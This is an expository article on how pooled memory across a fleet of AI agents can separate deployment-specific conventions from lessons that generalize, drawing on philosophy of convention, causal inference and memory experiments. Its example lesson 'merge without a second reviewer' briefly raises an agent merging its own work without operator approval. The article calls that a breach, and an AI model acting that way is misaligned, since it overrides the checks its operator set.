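# Telling local conventions apart from generalizable lessons in pooled agent experience

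## What makes a lesson local or general?

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that uses tools to carry out tasks such as editing code, running commands, filling in forms and answering customers. Developers normally fix the model's weights before release, so an agent that improves on the job does so mostly by keeping notes outside the model and rereading them later. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) treats this note-keeping as a form of learning that needs no retraining. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, distinguishes storing the raw record of a task, correcting that record, and drawing a rule for future tasks from many records. A *lesson* is a reusable statement, drawn from experience, about what to do in some situation or what follows from an action there.

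Many copies of one agent can work at once. Each works in a *deployment*, a setting such as a company, a codebase or a single user, with its own rules and tools. The *fleet* is all the deployed copies whose experience could be pooled. Suppose these agents write lessons after their tasks and send them to a *shared pool*, from which agents in every deployment can receive them. Agents in other companies can then avoid a mistake that an agent in one company has already made. But every lesson has a *scope*, the set of deployments and situations in which it holds, and the lesson's wording often doesn't show how wide its scope is.

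### Four lessons from one fleet

Take a fleet of coding agents that has sent these lessons to the pool:

- Wait and retry when a service says it has had too many requests.
- Name branches after the ticket number.
- Run the tests one at a time.
- Merge without a second reviewer.

A branch is a separate line of work on a codebase, a ticket is a numbered item in a company's task list, and merging a branch adds its changes to the main code. All four lessons are short instructions, and each worked for the agent that wrote it, but they are right for different reasons.

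The advice on retrying works because online services cap the requests they accept from one client in a given period, refuse the surplus, and accept requests again when the period ends. This works the same way at a bank and at a games studio. The advice is therefore a *general lesson*, meaning one that holds in nearly all deployments where its situation arises, including ones the fleet has not yet seen. It can occasionally fail, for example when a customer has used up a monthly allowance and waiting a minute achieves nothing. Support for a general lesson should be measured only across deployments where its situation can arise. *FedWorld* (Hou, 2026), a proposal for sharing rules between agents, divides the number of deployments that support a rule by the number in which the rule's precondition can occur. If a fleet has 40 deployments, 25 of them call a service with a cap, and retrying works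 in 24 of those, the rule's support is 24/25, or 96%. Dividing by all 40 would give a misleading 60%.

A *local convention* is a practice that is right in one deployment because people there have settled on it, such as naming branches after the ticket number. Other deployments could do it differently.

The lesson "run the tests one at a time" applies wherever tests share a database, so it is neither purely local nor fully general. Two tests that write to the same database can interfere with each other. For example, one may empty a table while the other is still reading it, causing a test to fail even though the code is correct. Running the tests in sequence prevents this. Where each test has its own database, the lesson only slows the tests down. 600 tests of two seconds each take 20 minutes in sequence, but two and a half minutes when split across eight machines.

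"Merge without a second reviewer" records a permission, though it reads like advice about procedure. The operator of one deployment (the company or person who runs the agent there and decides what it may do) told the agent it didn't need to wait for a colleague's approval.

### What a convention is

Most philosophers still start from David Lewis's account of convention in *Convention* (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises a convention, on his account, as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, where people can coordinate their actions in several ways to everyone's benefit. Driving on the right is the standard example. A convention perpetuates itself because nobody gains by departing from it alone.

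Lewis's definition has five clauses, and the branch names can satisfy each of them. Everyone in the company names branches after tickets. Everyone expects the others to do so. They have roughly the same preferences about outcomes. Each wants everyone to use ticket numbers as long as at most one person doesn't, perhaps because the script that links branches to tickets can't find a branch with any other name. And each would have wanted everyone to use a rival scheme, such as the author's initials and the date, if at most one person had departed from that scheme instead. Lewis adds that all this is common knowledge: everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

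Suppose two developers get 1 point each when their schemes agree and 0 when they differ. They get the same score whether both use tickets or both use initials, so a newcomer cannot work out from general knowledge of software which scheme the company uses. She has to look or ask. An agent has to do the same, because it cannot infer the next company's scheme from its success with ticket numbers in one company.

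Lewis's fifth clause gives a usable test, which is whether a different practice would have been right if everyone here had followed it. A different way of naming branches would have been, but a different way of retrying would not, because a service that had just refused a request would keep refusing even if the whole company retried it repeatedly.

Philosophers have disputed nearly every part of the definition, and some of their objections apply to agents. Wayne Davis argues that fashions are conventions even though people usually don't care how others dress and so have nothing to coordinate. A user's preference for dates written with the day first is similar. For a fleet, it makes little difference whether a practice solves a coordination problem or suits someone's taste, because people chose it and could have chosen another in either case. "Local convention" covers both. Tyler Burge objects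 that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists. He imagines an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. Similarly, a company handbook may say to name branches by ticket number without mentioning alternatives, so an agent that learns from the handbook won't see any there.

Whether something is a convention is separate from how widely it applies. Web services use the code 429 for "too many requests" by convention, and engineers could have picked another number. But services all over the web use it, so a lesson that mentions it applies widely. "The test server drops its connections at midnight" may be true in only one deployment without being a convention.

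Some experimental evidence suggests that agents' notes divide into local and general ones. In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) built a shared memory for five simulated users and seven agents, each a particular model with particular software around it. Every user had four preferences about the summary document an agent wrote after each task: its filename, its date format, the order of its sections and one banned kind of markup. After three rounds of work, the researchers froze the memory and set 20 new tasks. With the right notes, agents met 76–95% of the preferences. When the researchers gave every personal or agent-specific note to the wrong owner, agents met only 21–33% of the preferences, though the pass rate on the tasks held up. Knowledge about tasks was therefore useful to whoever received it, unlike the conventions, which helped only their owner. The split was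 this clean partly because the researchers had planted the preferences themselves and made them personal.

### The range between

Lewis allowed that conventionality comes in degrees, and the philosopher Cailin O'Connor goes further, expecting that "almost everything is at least a little conventional". Scope also comes in degrees. Some lessons hold in a single deployment, some hold in nearly all of them, and conditional lessons, such as the one about tests, fall in between.

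In Hou's retail example, cancelling an order after shipment leads to a refund or store credit, depending on the shop's policy. If two-thirds of the shops give refunds, a majority vote makes "cancelling gives a refund" the rule for everyone, and agents in the remaining third lose a correct belief. The vote fails because the rule no longer includes the shop policy it depends on. Hou therefore stores each rule with separate fields for the action, the state beforehand, the conditions, the effect and any exceptions. Similarly, "run the tests one at a time" becomes a general lesson only when it includes the condition "if they share a database".

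A *context tag* is a recorded condition, such as a repository, a tool version or a customer type, that limits where agents apply a lesson. Some tags are more useful than others in a new place. An agent in an unfamiliar codebase can use the tag "tests share a database" because it can check whether they do. The tag "only at this company" keeps the branch rule from doing harm elsewhere, but it gives no guidance to an agent at a company where the fleet has never worked.

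Parts of a single note can also differ in scope. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, a simulated user wanted the same filename and sections from every agent but a different date format from some of them. Their system stored the shared preferences in one entry and the exceptions in separate entries. In later rounds, the agents running on Codex, OpenAI's coding software, got the date format right in 26 of 27 documents. The system could share an entry with one user or all users, and with one agent or all agents, but not with just one team. A team's lesson would therefore reach too few readers or too many, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

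A lesson's scope can also change over time. Luo and colleagues note that knowledge in changing environments is typically conditional, and that outdated knowledge often fails without an obvious sign. For example, a team's lesson about running tests in sequence stops being worth following once each test has its own database, but no error shows that the lesson is outdated.

### True, readable, permitted

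It is easy to run together where a lesson is true, who may read it, and what an operator permits. Who may read it is a matter of *access*. Wang and colleagues separate access from truth with a short formula. For a memory entry *e*, they require

Aud(*e*) ⊆ G(*e*) ∩ D(*e*)

where Aud is the audience with access to the entry, G is the set of users and agents for which the entry is valid, and D is the set it can reach without exposing private information about the user it came from. The audience has to lie inside both limits, and the limits move independently. An agent at work on a customer's unreleased product might find that a popular library loses data under heavy load. That is true for everyone who uses the library, but a note that names the product should not leave the customer. The branch rule gives away next to nothing and is useless elsewhere. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning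 from Others, Acting for You*, make a similar point about colleagues, who may all be able to reuse a coding procedure though not its contributor's preferred naming convention.

The formula does not include permission to act, and more evidence cannot supply it. In many companies, the software would let an agent merge its own work without a fault, but the merge would still be a breach because the operator never agreed to it. A thousand clean merges across fifty companies might at most persuade the next operator to grant permission.

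| Lesson | Where it is true | Who may read it | Permission to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and retry | Nearly everywhere that services cap requests | Anyone, once the note omits customer details | Ordinary use of the service |
| Name branches after tickets | The company with that scheme | Usually harmless to share | Ordinary use of the codebase |
| Run tests one at a time | Wherever tests share a database | Anyone, unless the note describes private systems | Ordinary use of the codebase |
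| Merge without a second reviewer | The deployment whose operator said so | Perhaps only that operator, since it reveals a gap in the company's checks | A decision by each operator |

### Sharing too much and sharing too little

*Promotion* is moving a lesson from one deployment's memory to the shared pool. *CoMem* (2026), for instance, promotes an agent's private note once the agent has used it successfully a minimum number of times and the average score for those uses exceeds a running average for the environment. *Over-promotion* is sharing a lesson more widely than it holds, and *under-promotion* is failing to share one that would have helped elsewhere.

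Over-promotion causes harm through *negative transfer*, in which a lesson brought from one deployment worsens performance in another. Hu and colleagues measured something close to it on MemoryCode, a benchmark that scores generated code from 0 to 100 against rules that a user has given over many sessions. With Gemma 4-26B, agents that shared procedures but kept to their own user's preferences scored 57.63. When they could also retrieve other users' preferences, the score fell to 50.05, below the 56.24 of agents that shared nothing. Agents sometimes applied other users' preferences even though these were labeled with their source and agents were told not to apply them. Some of the loss may have come from crowding, since other users' preferences could take three of the ten places for retrieved preferences. The drop also varied considerably by model, with a low of 1.3 points for DeepSeek v4-flash.

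The harm from under-promotion is harder to notice, because nothing in a deployment's records shows that it lacked a lesson it needed. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, one agent learned from a task in the programming language Dart that a certain file error should pass through unchanged. Another agent, working for another user, failed that task in all three runs without the lesson and passed it in all three with it. Across all tasks, memory private to each user-agent pair raised the pass rate by 4.3 percentage points over no memory, and a single pool open to everyone raised it by 11.5. Many of those tasks were repeats, so a lesson could nearly be the answer. In a separate run on tasks that no agent had tried before, the gains were smaller, at 2.5 and 5.5 points.

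Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Hou writes the balance as

net gain = (1 − β)p₊ − αp₋

Here p₊ is the fraction of cases in which an agent is wrong and the pool holds a rule that would correct it, and p₋ is the fraction in which the agent is right but an unsuitable rule could override what it knows. β is the rate at which a filter withholds good rules, and α is the rate at which it lets unsuitable ones through. In 100 decisions with 30 cases of the first kind and 10 of the second, sharing every rule corrects 30 decisions and spoils 10, a net gain of 20. A filter that stops 8 of the 10 unsuitable rules but also withholds 6 of the 30 good ones has a net gain of 24 − 2 = 22. If it withholds 12 good ones, the net gain falls to 16, which is worse than having no filter. The formula weights all mistakes equally, although most operators would consider an unreviewed merge that breaks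 a payment system worse than a slow test run.

### The proposed remedies

There are five main proposals for deciding how widely to share a lesson. The simplest is to let the agent judge the scope when it writes the lesson, as in the system of Wang and colleagues. The second is to wait until independent deployments confirm the lesson. *MemCo* (2026) combines evidence from several agents and promotes a record once a cautious estimate of its success rate passes a threshold. The third is to use mixed-effects statistical models, which separate a lesson's measured effect into a part common to the fleet and a part specific to each deployment. The fourth is to attach a context tag stating the lesson's condition, so that agents apply the lesson only where the condition holds. The fifth is human review, in which the decision goes to a person who knows the deployments or has the authority to grant what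 the lesson assumes.

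## Why can one deployment not show how far its lesson reaches?

A deployment's own record of what worked cannot show how widely a lesson applies, however long the record grows, so each of the five proposals adds something to it.

### The argument

An action's outcome depends partly on the context in which the agent takes it. Within one deployment, many features of that context never change, because every task comes with the same database, reviewers and house rules. A lesson's scope depends on what would happen if those features were different, so the deployment's records can't show whether an action that works there would also work elsewhere.

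In symbols, the outcome is

y = f(a, v, k)

where a is the action, v stands for the features of the context that vary from task to task, and k for those that stay fixed. Every record from one deployment has the same value of k, say k₀. Two functions that agree at k₀ and disagree everywhere else predict exactly the same records. Statisticians say that a quantity in this position is not identified. The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call a causal question identifiable when any two models that satisfy the same assumptions and imply the same data also give the same answer to it. Here, two models imply the same data and give opposite answers.

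Suppose an agent works at a company where the tests share a database, and it has run the suite 400 times on correct code. When it ran the tests in parallel, 60 of 200 runs failed. When it ran them one at a time, 2 of 200 failed. A broad explanation is that running tests in parallel causes false failures everywhere, perhaps because the testing software is unreliable under load. A narrow explanation is that it causes them only where tests share a database. Both explanations predict these results equally well, so the results don't favour either. If the agent considered the broad explanation three times as likely as the narrow one before the 400 runs, it should still do so afterwards.

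More runs at the same company would make the estimate more precise but leave those odds at three to one. The estimated benefit of running in sequence from the 400 runs is 29 percentage points, give or take 6.5. With 40,000 runs, the margin would shrink to about 0.65 points.

Now suppose a second company gives each test its own database, and ten parallel runs there all pass. The chance of that is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, on the broad account and 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, on the narrow one. The odds move by a factor of 32, from three to one for the broad account to about eleven to one against it. Ten runs in another place did what 40,000 in the first place could not. (The calculation assumes that the companies differ in nothing else that affects the tests.)

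One deployment can still show that a lesson is *not* universal, since one place where it reliably fails is enough.

### Ways around the argument

A feature that looks fixed may vary a little. If the company has an older service whose tests each have their own database, its records already contain the comparison. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) considers splitting the data from one setting in this way. The split must use something the outcome doesn't influence, such as which service the tests belong to, and not whether a developer later reported a bug. With a proper split, the method's guarantee against naming false causes still holds, but the paper leaves open how many true causes it can find. The older service may also use another programming language, and then the company can't tell from its records which difference matters.

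The agent can also create the variation. It could temporarily give each test its own database, run the suite in parallel and see whether the failures stop. Where an agent can change a feature, and knows which one to change, this is better evidence than watching, and a randomized trial is better still. The method works less well for conventions, though. An agent that names one branch after its author's initials learns only what happens when one member departs from the scheme. Lewis's test depends on what would have happened if the whole company had adopted another scheme, and an agent can't arrange that.

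People often generalize correctly from a single case because they draw on knowledge from elsewhere. Nelson Goodman contrasts two examples in *The New Riddle of Induction*, a chapter of his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity makes it more credible that other pieces do, but finding that one man in a lecture room is a third son does not make it more credible that the other men there are. The two generalizations have the same form. Goodman calls the one about copper *lawlike*, meaning that its instances can confirm it, whether or not it is true, and the one about third sons *accidental*.

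One explanation he considers is background knowledge that samples of one material usually conduct alike, while men in an audience usually differ in how many older brothers they have. Agents can use similar knowledge. An agent that knows how services cap requests can generalize the retry lesson from one refusal. An agent that has seen naming schemes vary between companies but not within them can infer from one company's branches how to name the next branch there, but not elsewhere. But this knowledge is itself evidence from other settings, which a language model gets largely from its training text, so it doesn't refute the argument.

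Goodman also found the explanation incomplete, because the background generalization must itself be lawlike. "Things of one material conduct alike" supports a step from iron to copper. "Things of one material, or on one desk, conduct alike" would also support a step to the objects on a desk. Nobody accepts that step, but explaining why the generalization is bad raises the original problem again. A fleet has the same problem with the rule "share this lesson with similar companies", because it must still decide which similarities count.

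Nelson Goodman's best-known example is the invented word "grue". It applies to things examined before a certain time if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, so the same observations fit contradictory predictions about emeralds first examined later. In the same way, a fleet's records alone might not rule out the rule "run the tests in sequence at every company served so far, and in parallel at all others", even though nobody would propose it.

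The wording of a lesson doesn't show how far it reaches either. Goodman points out that "all grass is green" is equivalent to "all grass in London or elsewhere is green", so a general lesson can name a place. He also points out that a description can replace any name, so a lesson can be local without naming anything. The branch rule, for example, is local but mentions no company. A filter that kept local any lesson naming a company, person or place, and shared the rest, would therefore misclassify some lessons.

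An explanation of why the lesson works is more useful because it can supply the missing condition. Suppose the agent reads the logs and finds that one test emptied a table while another was reading it. The narrow account, that tests must run in sequence only if they share a database, becomes more likely without any evidence from a second company. This inference still relies on general knowledge of databases, and it can mislead because the log shows one way for tests to interfere but doesn't rule out others. Tests with separate databases may collide by writing to the same temporary file, and an agent that has learned the narrow rule will run them in parallel.

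A deployment's records can't show how a lesson depends on features that never vary there, unless the agent knows something about those features from elsewhere.

### What several deployments add

A fleet that records where each result came from can look for relationships that stay the same across deployments. Peters and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure called invariant causal prediction. The procedure takes an outcome, a list of features that might cause it, and data from several environments. For every possible set of features, it tests whether the outcome depends on those features in the same way in every environment. It then keeps only the features that appear in all the sets that pass.

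Suppose companies A and B each have many projects and run each project's tests in parallel. The chance of a false failure is 30% where a project's tests share a database and 1% where they don't. Tests share a database in 80% of A's projects and 20% of B's. The fleet has also recorded each project's programming language. Among Python projects, the shares are 90% in A and 10% in B.

| Features taken into account | False failures in A | False failures in B | Same relationship? |
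|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 6.8% | No |
| Language (Python projects shown) | 27.1% | 3.9% | No |
| Shared database | 30% if shared, 1% if not | 30% if shared, 1% if not | Yes |
| Both | 30% if shared, 1% if not, in any language | The same | Yes |

The shared database is the only feature in both passing sets, so the procedure returns it alone. With data from company A only, every set would pass, including the empty one, so the procedure would return nothing. Peters and colleagues prove that this happens with any single environment, and that adding environments can enlarge but never shrink the set of causes that unlimited data would reveal. If the fleet merges both companies' records and discards their origin, each test has more data, but the fleet is back to one environment and can identify fewer causes.

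The procedure keeps the chance of naming a false cause below a level chosen in advance, such as 5%, provided its assumptions hold. The main assumption is that differences between environments never affect the outcome directly. A company that automatically reruns failed tests and records only the last result would violate it. A second assumption, made in most of the analysis, is that no hidden factor influences both the features and the outcome. Third, some set of recorded features must predict the outcome in the same way everywhere. If the fleet records only whether a branch name carries the ticket number, no set passes, because that feature predicts acceptance in one company and rejection in another. If the fleet also records whether the name matches the house scheme, that feature passes, and the lesson that generalizes is to copy the scheme of the existing branches.

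This procedure needs someone to list the features in advance. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method that has a model learn them from raw data instead. The method searches for features for which the same predictor is best in every environment. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out how many environments that takes, assuming unlimited data from each one. In its model, some features relate to the correct answer in the same way everywhere, while d environmental features relate to it differently in each environment. When the features combine linearly, the method finds the right predictor if there are more than d environments, under mild conditions. With d or fewer, some predictor that uses environmental features also meets the method's requirement, and it makes fewer errors in the training environments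 than the right one.

Suppose two irrelevant features track a lesson's success with strengths 1 and 3 in company A, and 2 and 1 in company B. Each feature's strength differs between the companies, but twice the first plus the second has strength 2 × 1 + 3 = 5 in A and 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 in B. A learner that can combine features will find this combination and treat it as general. In a third company where both strengths are 3, the combination has strength 2 × 3 + 3 = 9, which shows that it isn't general. Each new environment adds an equation that a combination of irrelevant features has to satisfy, and once there are more equations than features, a combination usually can't satisfy them all.

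Rosenfeld and colleagues show that when features combine non-linearly, a predictor can match the right one on nearly all the training data and still fail in an environment unlike those it was trained on. Its accuracy there can approach zero if the environmental correlations reverse.

Other results suggest that fewer environments can suffice. Arjovsky and colleagues had a similar requirement in their theory, but they called it pessimistic and reported that two environments were often enough in their experiments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) analyses a simple family of problems in which two environments determine the right answer, but a version of invariant risk minimization misses it because its objective is flawed.

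The threshold of d environments applies to a learner that can combine features freely. A written lesson usually has a few candidate conditions, so the threshold does not determine how many deployments a fleet needs. If a lesson depends on exactly one of eight conditions, three deployments can identify it, provided that each condition is present in a different subset of the three and the results are free of noise. Three deployments that all have all eight conditions could not show which one matters, so how deployments differ is at least as important as how many there are.

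### Which differences matter

Any two companies differ in thousands of ways, and most of these are irrelevant to a given lesson. Pearl and Bareinboim study which ones matter under the name *transportability*, the conditions under which a causal effect measured in one population can be carried over to another. In their example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and estimate a treatment's effect in each age group. New York's population is older. If the effect at a given age is the same in both cities, the New York effect is the average of the age-specific effects, weighted by New York's ages:

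P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group, and the sum runs over all age groups. "Do" means the researchers set the treatment themselves, and the star marks New York.

The same formula works for the tests. Running them in sequence lowers the false failure rate by 29 percentage points where projects share a database and has no effect where they don't. Projects share a database 80% of the time in company A and 20% of the time in company B, so the average benefit is 0.8 × 29 = 23.2 points in A and 0.2 × 29 = 5.8 points in B. A fleet can predict the benefit in B from A's results and the fraction of B's projects that share a database.

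The formula depends on choosing the right z. Suppose the researchers recorded language proficiency instead of age, and proficiency matters only as a sign of age. If New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos but learn languages earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting by proficiency would make it wrong. If the difference in proficiency comes from a difference in age, the result may need reweighting. Because nobody recorded age, the data are consistent with both explanations. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transporting a result requires knowing the mechanisms behind the differences, which can't be learned from statistics alone. A fleet that tags the lesson about tests with "Python" makes the same kind of error if the tag is only a proxy for a shared database.

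A *selection diagram* records what might differ between two places. It has an arrow from each cause to its effect, and an extra marker on every variable whose mechanism might differ. A missing marker means the mechanism is assumed to be the same in both places. If every variable has a marker, nothing learned in one place helps in the other. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure that uses such a diagram to decide whether an effect can be transported from one place to the other. Somebody still has to draw the diagram, and for a fleet of agents that means knowing, for each lesson, what could differ at a company the fleet may never have seen. The diagram does turn a vague question about whether a lesson applies into a short list of things to check.

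### Rules and conventions in games

Researchers who train agents to play cooperative games had a version of this problem before agents kept written notes. They usually trained agents by *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. These agents learn both the game's rules and private conventions, and researchers can't tell from the scores which is which.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and score only if they pick the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the other is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine and earn 1 point with their training partner. But agents trained separately settle on different levers, and two strangers choosing at random among the nine would average 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the better choice with a stranger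 because it is the only one that both can single out.

Their method, Other-Play, trains an agent with a partner whose labels the programmers have shuffled. They supply a list Φ of *symmetries*, relabellings that leave the game unchanged, and the agent maximizes its average score over all of them:

maximize the average over φ in Φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

J is the score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, and φ relabels the partner's strategy. A habit such as "pull the third lever" scores low, because after relabeling the partner's third lever is a different lever. The training comes close to applying Lewis's test automatically, because it removes habits that would have worked equally well with the labels exchanged.

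The main experiment used Hanabi, a card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own and can give only a limited number of hints. Swapping the five colours leaves the game unchanged. A perfect score is 25. Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method and paired them with one another. Self-play agents averaged 23.97 with their training partner and 2.52 with the others. Other-Play agents averaged 23.93 and 15.32. When the agents also learned to predict which cards were playable, the average with unfamiliar partners was 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it.

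Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two agents. They averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The researchers call these results preliminary.

Some conventions survived the training. One agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a habit that exchanging the colours leaves intact. The method removes only the arbitrary choices that someone has listed. Later researchers tried to do without the list. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) got competitive results by training agents at several levels together, each learning to respond to the one a level below. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) has the computer learn the symmetries, including some that go beyond relabelling.

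Other-Play avoids conventions, but an agent at a company has to follow them. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, stored knowledge of the task separately from knowledge of each partner's conventions. Their network has one task module shared across all partners and a separate module for each partner. It chooses an action by multiplying the scores that the task module and the current partner's module give to each option. During training, a penalty pushes the task module towards the average of the best responses to all the partners.

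Suppose four partners all pull arm 1 in one situation, but in another, two pull arm 2 and two pull arm 4. The average puts all its weight on arm 1 in the first situation and splits it evenly between arms 2 and 4 in the second. With a fifth partner, the agent keeps the task module and starts a new partner module. It pulls arm 1 at once in the first situation, where all four partners agreed, and has only arms 2 and 4 to try in the second.

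Shih and colleagues tested this on a lever-like game with eight arms, a block-placing task and a one-colour version of Hanabi. They report that agents with the penalty generally adapted best to new partners. In the lever and block games, these agents also did better than a similar network without the penalty when the task changed but the partner was familiar. The tasks were tiny, and the agents always knew which partner they had.

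Twenty-three pairs of people also played a lever game, communicating only through their choices. After five tries at one version, each pair moved to a new one. On the first try at the new version, pairs coordinated much better where the two good options were the same as before than where those options had changed. People carried over the convention they had formed with their partner.

The task module treats agreement among partners as a sign of a rule, but partners can also agree by chance. If four partners each choose at random between two equally good arms, all four choose the same one with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight. With ten partners, the probability falls to about one in 500. Those figures assume that the partners choose independently, but companies copy one another's templates and default settings, so ten companies that name branches the same way may all be following one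 original choice.

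## Can an agent judge a lesson's scope when it writes the lesson?

A language model's training text covers thousands of companies, so the model can often guess which details of a lesson would differ elsewhere. Relying on that guess is the way of setting scope that takes the least work, because no other deployment has to try the lesson first. The agent that did the work, or a second model that reads the record of it, decides from the lesson's content who should receive it. However, the model may know too little about the other deployments, or the lesson's wording may mislead it.

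### Labelling each lesson with an audience

MIXUA, a memory system by Wang and colleagues, gives every entry one of four labels. GLOBAL entries go to everyone, USER entries to one user with any agent, AGENT entries to all users of one agent, and PAIR entries to one user working with one agent. A fleet of identical copies has only one kind of agent, so PAIR means the same as USER and AGENT the same as GLOBAL. The writer then only has to choose between "this user" and "everyone".

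Two kinds of model call decide a lesson's scope. A model called the splitter reads the record of a task, including whether the work passed, and sorts the details worth keeping into two streams. The reusable stream gets the technical lesson, which covers what the task required, what failed and what fixed it. The protected stream gets whatever is true of the user rather than the task, including "their conventions for output, naming, and tools". Separate writers then turn each stream into entries, each with a situation, a lesson and a label. The writer for the protected stream can use only the labels USER and PAIR. A convention that the splitter mistakes for a technical lesson can therefore reach every user, while a general lesson in the protected stream stays with one user.

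Wang and colleagues instruct the writer to use GLOBAL for anything not tied to one user or agent, even a fact about a single task. For example, the fix for one bug in a public library is GLOBAL, even if it's useful in few places, because anyone who meets that bug can use it.

In some versions of the system, a model also reviews the whole store after every round of tasks and can widen or narrow an entry's label. It is given each entry's text, label and owner, but no record of how often the lesson worked. It has to judge whom the lesson serves, and it treats the same fact under two different labels as a reason to widen both. For one simulated user, two agents had separately recorded the same workspace convention as PAIR. The review moved both entries to USER and merged them a round later.

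The main experiment ran three rounds of 171 attempts on tasks from seven public benchmarks. The researchers rotated the tasks so that agents often got one that someone else had tried. In the second and third rounds, the pass rate was 16.3 percentage points higher with labels and review than without memory, and 11.5 points higher with a single pool open to everyone. Agents followed 89% of their users' preferences with labels and review, compared with 11% with the single pool.

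That comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the labels, because the single pool never received the protected stream. When the researchers added it, the pool's gain rose to 13.2 points, though agents still followed only 15% of the preferences. On tasks that nobody had tried before, the labelled memory gained 10.1 points and the single pool 5.5. The advantage may not last as a fleet grows. With 100 users, the labelled memory gained 5.8 points and the single pool 7.3, but the difference was not statistically significant and the researchers ran that test only once.

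The researchers knew the correct owner of each planted preference, so they could check the labels for mistakes. With Claude Opus 5 as the writer, one user's preference appeared in another user's memory in 4.8% of checks without the review and 3.6% with it. With a coding agent as the writer, the rates were 1.3% and 0.9%.

The coding agent more often made the opposite mistake, apparently keeping many preferences too local. Three of each user's four preferences were the same for every agent, so they belonged under USER. But agents met only 41–46% of the preferences when they could see only the USER entries, compared with 55–79% when they could see only the PAIR entries. In separate runs with the review, they met 70–84% with only USER entries and 13–28% with only PAIR entries, which suggests that the review corrected much of the problem.

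Ordinary task lessons had no known correct scope, so the evidence about their labels is the pass rate. Apart from some planted files, everyone given a task had the same codebase and tools, so a note about a codebase was right for anyone who worked on it later. In a fleet that works for many companies, each with its own codebase, a note may be right for only one of them. The experiment doesn't show whether a writer would recognize that "the test server drops its connections at midnight" describes one company's server.

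Wang and colleagues also tested whether careful wording could replace a label. They gave agents build tasks in which each agent needed a different setting, and left room in the prompt for about one note per label. With the AGENT label, agents passed 89% of the tasks. Without it, the writer had to put the lesson in a GLOBAL entry that began with a condition such as "when agent X builds", and agents passed 40%, often because a different note filled the only slot. With normal space, the figures were 93% and 85%. Agents can use a condition in the text to decide when a note applies, but a label also keeps the note from taking up space in other agents' prompts.

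Labelling saves time more than money. Counting the cost of writing memory, the version with review cost $3.43 per task, compared with $1.77 for the single pool and $0.30 for no memory. The coding agent brought this down to $1.22.

### Sharing the procedure and keeping the preference

A label applies to a whole entry, but a lesson can contain both a general part and a local part. Hu and colleagues propose separating them in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*. Their system, ShareMem, shares how to do a task and which preferences to consult, but takes the preferences themselves from the receiving user's own memory. The branch rule would become "before creating a branch, look up this user's naming scheme", and "ticket number" would stay at the company that uses it. An agent at a company that uses initials could then follow the shared part without harm.

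ShareMem builds its shared pool in two stages:

1. A model compares the record of a task with up to five similar experiences in the user's own store. It may add an experience, replace one, remove one or change nothing. It has instructions to replace each concrete value with a named blank, such as {naming_scheme}.
2. Only the accepted changes go on to the shared pool. For each change, a model finds up to five similar shared experiences and decides separately whether to alter the pool. Removing an experience locally does not automatically remove it for everyone.

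When a new task arrives, ShareMem ranks the user's own experiences together with the shared ones and gives the agent at most five. It starts with experiences from the closest scope, such as the same website, and uses broader ones only to fill the remaining places. It provides preferences separately, giving the agent up to ten at the start and letting it search for more as it works, but only in its own user's store.

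The local stage seems to help. On MemoryCode, the benchmark of users' coding rules, Hu and colleagues also wrote raw sessions straight into the shared pool. Scores fell on all three sets of dialogues, by 4.9, 0.2 and 6.0 points, and the pools grew from 40, 17 and 1 entries under the two-stage method to between 67 and 82. The highest score came with the one-entry pool, so variety in what users shared can't explain that score.

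On Mind2Web, a benchmark of recorded tasks on real websites, agents predict each step from the current page. Sharing raised the rate of correct steps by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points over memory local to each user, depending on the model. With Qwen 3.6-27B, the rate rose from 43.06% to 47.16%. Mind2Web has no user preferences, so these gains show the value of sharing procedures but not how well the system separates procedures from preferences. The researchers had also given each website's training examples to one user and its test tasks to another. When they spread the examples so that about half of the test tasks had local experience from the same site, the gain fell to 1.30 points, and when 99% did, it disappeared.

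The control described earlier, in which agents could also retrieve other users' preferences, provides better evidence for the separation. Gemma's score on MemoryCode fell with this wider access. On VitaBench 2.0, which simulates services such as food delivery and travel booking, the wider access lowered average success for all four models, by 0.2 to 3.2 points. One agent ordered a hot milk tea because another user had once done so, even though its own user's memory specified extra ice.

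The reminders about which preferences to consult also seem useful. On MemoryCode, adding local and shared procedures raised Qwen's score by 9.48 points when the agent could search for preferences during the task, but by 1.37 points when it had only the preferences retrieved at the start.

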